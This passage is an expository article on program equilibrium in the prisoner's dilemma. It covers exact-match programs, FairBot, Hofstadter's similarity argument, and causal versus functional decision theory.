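Authors therefore have to coordinate on a method and its settings instead of on exact text, and they have far fewer options to choose from. Suppose 12% of authors submit the most common exact-match text, as in the earlier example with twenty choices of wording. An author who submits that text earns 1.12 on average if nobody else cooperates with it. An author who submits FairBot does better if more than 12% of authors submit programs that cooperate with FairBot.

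What a program tries to prove also matters. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, a program that looks for a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none, would defect against its own copy, because Löb's theorem leads to a proof of mutual defection. Programs that use shared random numbers also need the same source of randomness. They still halt if their values of ε differ, but their behavior becomes harder to predict.

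In games with several good outcomes, the players must also agree on which one to aim for. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games run into this coordination or bargaining problem, and they list its solution as an open question.

Measuring similarity can narrow the choice of equilibrium in symmetric games, because programs that act differently towards each other can't be very similar. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves this for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. If the measure treats both players alike, rates copies as the most similar, and meets one further condition, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them.

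## Whether the same text means the same decision

Howard devised the exact-match program to make sense of an older argument that people should cooperate when they play against someone just like themselves, because both players will choose alike. Exact-match programs do cooperate with their copies, but a programmer can justify submitting one without relying on the argument's most disputed step.

### The similarity argument

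According to Howard, Rapoport put the argument forward in 1966 without pressing it strongly, and later supported a different solution. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version in 1977 and again in 1985, as *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) recounts. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, spells out the reasoning most fully. With the standard payoffs, it goes like this:

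1. Both players are fully rational, both know this, and both face the same situation.
2. Reason alone determines what they do. Guilt, loyalty and habit play no part.
3. A valid argument convinces every rational person, so both players will reach the same conclusion.
4. They will therefore either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each.
5. Each player prefers 2 to 1, so each should cooperate.

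Hofstadter compares the players to two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who each divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other. If one child first writes 49 and then finds the mistake, that child now expects the other to have 39 as well, but the correction hasn't changed what is on the other's paper. Hofstadter concludes that a player should cooperate even if the other player's answer is already in a sealed envelope on the table.

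Tossing a coin doesn't help. If both players cooperate with the same probability p, each gets 1 + p on average, which is highest when p is 1.

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends, who each chose once whether to cooperate or defect against all nineteen others. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated, and $19 if all had defected. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to the idea. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record a defection. The result shows how risky step 3 is with real reasoners, though it doesn't refute an argument about ideal ones.

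The main philosophical dispute is about step 5. One player's action has no effect on the other's, and defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher whatever the other does. Step 3 implies only that both players will do whatever is rational. If defecting is rational, a player who cooperates has made a mistake, and nothing in the argument implies that the other player will make it too. Defenders of step 5 reply that a player who is still deciding doesn't yet know which action is rational, and should treat the answer as settling both players' actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that both views still have committed supporters.

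The dispute can arise even when the players aren't exactly alike. Suppose the other player takes the same action with probability q, whichever action that is. A player who treats their own action as evidence about the other's expects 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from defecting, so cooperation looks better if q is above 3/4. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, recommend cooperating when q is 90%, which gives 1.8 instead of 1.2. A player who considers only what an action causes still defects.

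### From similar people to identical programs

Howard compares Rapoport's reasoning to that of a Calvinist who avoids sin in order to have been saved. Howard's model replaces people with programs, so Howard doesn't have to decide whether such reasoning makes sense. Each player is given the opponent's program rather than the knowledge that the opponent is rational. The model doesn't assume that the players are rational, or even that a rational choice always exists.

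Some steps of the argument are then easy to check, because "just like me" means "has the same program". Two copies of a program that doesn't randomise receive the same input, namely their own text, so they must take the same action. For two copies of an always-defect program, that action is defection. Being alike guarantees only that the actions match, and the programs need a further instruction to cooperate. The exact-match program M has that instruction because its author included it.

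Howard considered the result essentially Rapoport's argument. The result preserves Rapoport's conclusion, but the program only checks whether its opponent is similar and follows an instruction to cooperate, rather than inferring from the similarity that it should.

Only one of Rubinstein's three reasons for cooperating, "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me", has a condition that a program can check. Rubinstein claims only that this reason isn't illogical. "I defect if and only if my opponent is like me" is just as well defined, but two players who follow it each get a payoff of 1.

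The solution that Rapoport later supported tries to rescue another of the three, "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates". Nigel Howard (not the inventor of MIRROR) arranged conditional strategies in levels. The first player chooses a rule for responding to the second's action, and the second chooses a rule for responding to that rule. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium in which the first player imitates the second's action and the second cooperates only with an imitator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nothing determines which player takes which role, and that a player who has announced a rule may gain by ignoring it. It presents conditional strategies as more convincing when they are algorithms a designer builds into an agent than when they are intentions a player forms during a game.

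### What the author of an exact-match program has to believe

Someone who writes an exact-match program is such a designer, and can treat the other player's choice as fixed. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will submit M with probability m, and an always-defect program otherwise. Submitting M gives player 1 an average payoff of 1 + m, and an always-defect program gives 1, so M is better whenever m is above 0.

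In this calculation, player 1's submission affects what player 2's program reads, and so what that program does, through ordinary cause and effect. The calculation doesn't assume that player 1's choice affects which program player 2 submits, or is even evidence about it. It would be the same if player 2 were a very different kind of person or had found M by accident.

Causal decision theory, which ranks options by what they cause, therefore recommends defecting against a twin but can recommend submitting M. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar change of advice. In their example, an agent that follows causal decision theory can rewrite its own code before it is copied and plays the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. The theory recommends rewriting the code to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and get 2 each. If the agent misses this chance, the theory recommends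 defecting after the copying, even though the agent's goals haven't changed, because each copy now controls only its own action.

A program game works through a different causal route. Rewriting an agent before it is copied changes both players' code, whereas submitting a program changes only one text, which the other program then reads:

| Decision | What it affects | What causal decision theory recommends |
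|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action against a twin | One's own action | Defect |
| Designing an agent before someone copies it | Both copies' actions | Make it cooperate with its copy |
| Submitting a program that M will read | One's own action and M's | Submit M |
| Overriding one's program after M has read it | One's own action | Defect |

Soares and Fallenstein add that anyone who can reprogram just one of the two agents after the copying should make it defect. With exact-match programs, player 1 gains from this only by changing a copy of M after the other copy has finished reading it. If player 1 makes the change before then, the other copy defects.

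Similarity between the authors can still matter because it may affect how likely they are to submit the same text. But even two ideal reasoners who agree on the best rule may write it differently.

### When identical texts act differently

Programs with different texts can make the same decision, because many texts compute the same function. A test for identical text therefore misses some pairs of players that would make the same decision.

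However, programs that compute the same function can still act differently in a match. M and its self-sacrificing duplicate compute the same function, but they act differently when they meet because each reads the other's text, and the two texts differ. When two copies of M meet, both the function and the input are the same, so they act the same way.

Even identical texts can act differently if something outside the text affects the result:

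| What differs between the two copies | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The player's number | "If I am player 1, cooperate; otherwise defect" | Player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 3 |
| Stored data | "If my file records a past defection, defect; otherwise cooperate" | A copy with an empty file gets 0 against a copy whose file records a defection |
| The interpreter, which carries out the program's instructions | "If 1/2 is greater than 0, cooperate; otherwise defect", written in Python | Python 3 computes 0.5 and cooperates, but Python 2 rounds down to 0 and defects |
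| Random numbers | "Toss a coin to decide" | The two actions differ half the time |

Howard counted any data that a program uses as part of the program. Players in the imaginary tournament may remember earlier games, but doing so changes their type. Suppose the players in a clique start with the same exact-match program, and each keeps and uses a record of past opponents. Once two players' records differ, they are no longer copies under Howard's rule, so they defect against each other even if nobody has edited the code.

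Applying the same rule to the player's number would defeat the purpose of Tennenholtz's general program, because players 1 and 2 would always count as having different programs and could never match. Tennenholtz keeps the number outside the text and points out that the same program may run differently for different players. The proof of equilibrium still holds when the players act differently, because it requires only that nobody gain by submitting another text.

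Differences between interpreters are more dangerous. When both copies run on the same kind of interpreter, M never earns 0 because an opponent with the same text must also cooperate. But suppose player 2 submits M and secretly runs it on an interpreter that swaps "cooperate" and "defect". Player 1's copy finds identical text and cooperates, player 2's copy defects, and player 1 gets 0. Howard and Tennenholtz avoid this problem by having the rules of the game determine how the programs run.

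### Whether two copies are really two players

Howard considered the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, so they aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma. Howard's reply relies on the version of the program that compares only the subroutine for the prisoner's dilemma. Two such programs can cooperate while differing in everything else, so Howard concludes that they are separate individuals, as human twins are.

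P and Q, which recognise each other but not themselves, are a further answer to the objection. It doesn't apply to them because neither is a copy of the other, and they still cooperate.

Both replies change the example, but the objection also fails for two exact copies of M if the players are the people who submit them. Each person receives a separate payoff, could have submitted a different program, and would rather get 3 than 2. There would be no dilemma if one person submitted both programs and kept both payoffs, just as there is none for a gene that two relatives share.

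The objection is stronger against the similarity argument. If two people must make the same choice, the outcomes in which only one defects are impossible. Removing them from the payoff table leaves an easy choice between 2 each and 1 each. A critic can then say that the argument solves a different game. Its defenders can agree and still maintain that anyone facing a twin is playing that easier game.

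### Functional decision theory

Some decision theorists have tried to turn the similarity argument into a general theory. They argue that an agent considering a different action should imagine its decision algorithm producing a different output, which changes what every instance of that algorithm does, rather than only its own body or hardware acting differently. Soares and Fallenstein trace this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published it in 2010 as part of timeless decision theory, and to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently.

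*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops the idea under a new name. Under this theory, an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. In the paper's example, two psychological twins get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Twins who follow causal decision theory both defect. Twins who follow functional decision theory compare only the two outcomes in which they act alike, so they both cooperate.

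The theory depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, a relation between two physical systems that compute the same function. If one working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, another on the far side of the world will too, even if it has a different design. A coincidental similarity, such as both calculators being pink, doesn't count, because buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other.

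A system can also depend on an agent's decision function by containing an accurate model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to also take an open box containing $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because the prediction, like a twin's choice, depends on the player's decision function. Howard had noticed that a slow program effectively faces Newcomb's problem when it meets the fast program that predicts and copies its action.

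Functional decision theory and exact matching therefore respond to different kinds of likeness:

| The other player | Does M cooperate? | Does the other's action depend on the agent's decision function? |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes | Yes |
| A copy with an added comment that changes nothing it computes | No | Yes |
| The same decision function in another programming language | No | Yes |
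| An accurate predictor of the agent | No | Yes |
| A program that always cooperates | No | No |

In the middle column, M is the player and the other player is a copy, variant or predictor of M. In the last column, the player follows functional decision theory.

An agent that follows functional decision theory doesn't cooperate with everything that can cooperate. If it has to choose an action against M, and its own text isn't M, it defects, because M checks only the text and will defect whatever the agent decides. If the agent could instead choose which program to submit, and expected the other player to submit M, it would submit M too, as a causal reasoner would.

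### Which differences in code should count

To apply functional decision theory, an agent has to know which other systems compute its decision function. Differences in spacing and comments clearly shouldn't matter, but there is no agreed rule for other differences between programs.

Requiring two agents to give the same answer to every possible question would be too strict, because they might reason identically about the prisoner's dilemma but choose different opening moves in chess. No algorithm could check such a requirement in general. Howard's solution was to compare only the part of each program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, but a program may not have a separate part for playing it.

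Requiring only the same answer in the present case would be too lenient. A broken calculator that always shows 7336 gives the same answer as a working one for 6288 + 1048. But its output doesn't depend on the same function, because it would still show 7336 if the sum came to something else. Likewise, a program that always cooperates makes the same move as a cooperating agent, but it would still cooperate if the agent defected.

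The problem with this explanation is that the sum can't come to anything else, and a fixed decision function can't give a different output for the same input. An agent that considers both options is therefore reasoning about at least one logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning.

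One proposal is for the agent to imagine using a different decision function, since it is impossible for its actual function to behave differently than it does. But a predictor in Newcomb's problem models the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine how the predictor would act if that function behaved differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that may turn out to be impossible. People can also think about how others predict them. The theory assumes that an agent can identify what depends on its decision, but does not explain how. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier discussed two partial attempts to formalise such reasoning, and found neither fully satisfactory.

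*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks whether such "what if" questions have correct answers. Someone who describes a decision problem from outside can replace one agent with another and compare the results, but this divides the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world can't observe how its surroundings would respond to a different choice. The exact-match program doesn't need to answer "what if" questions, because it only compares two texts.
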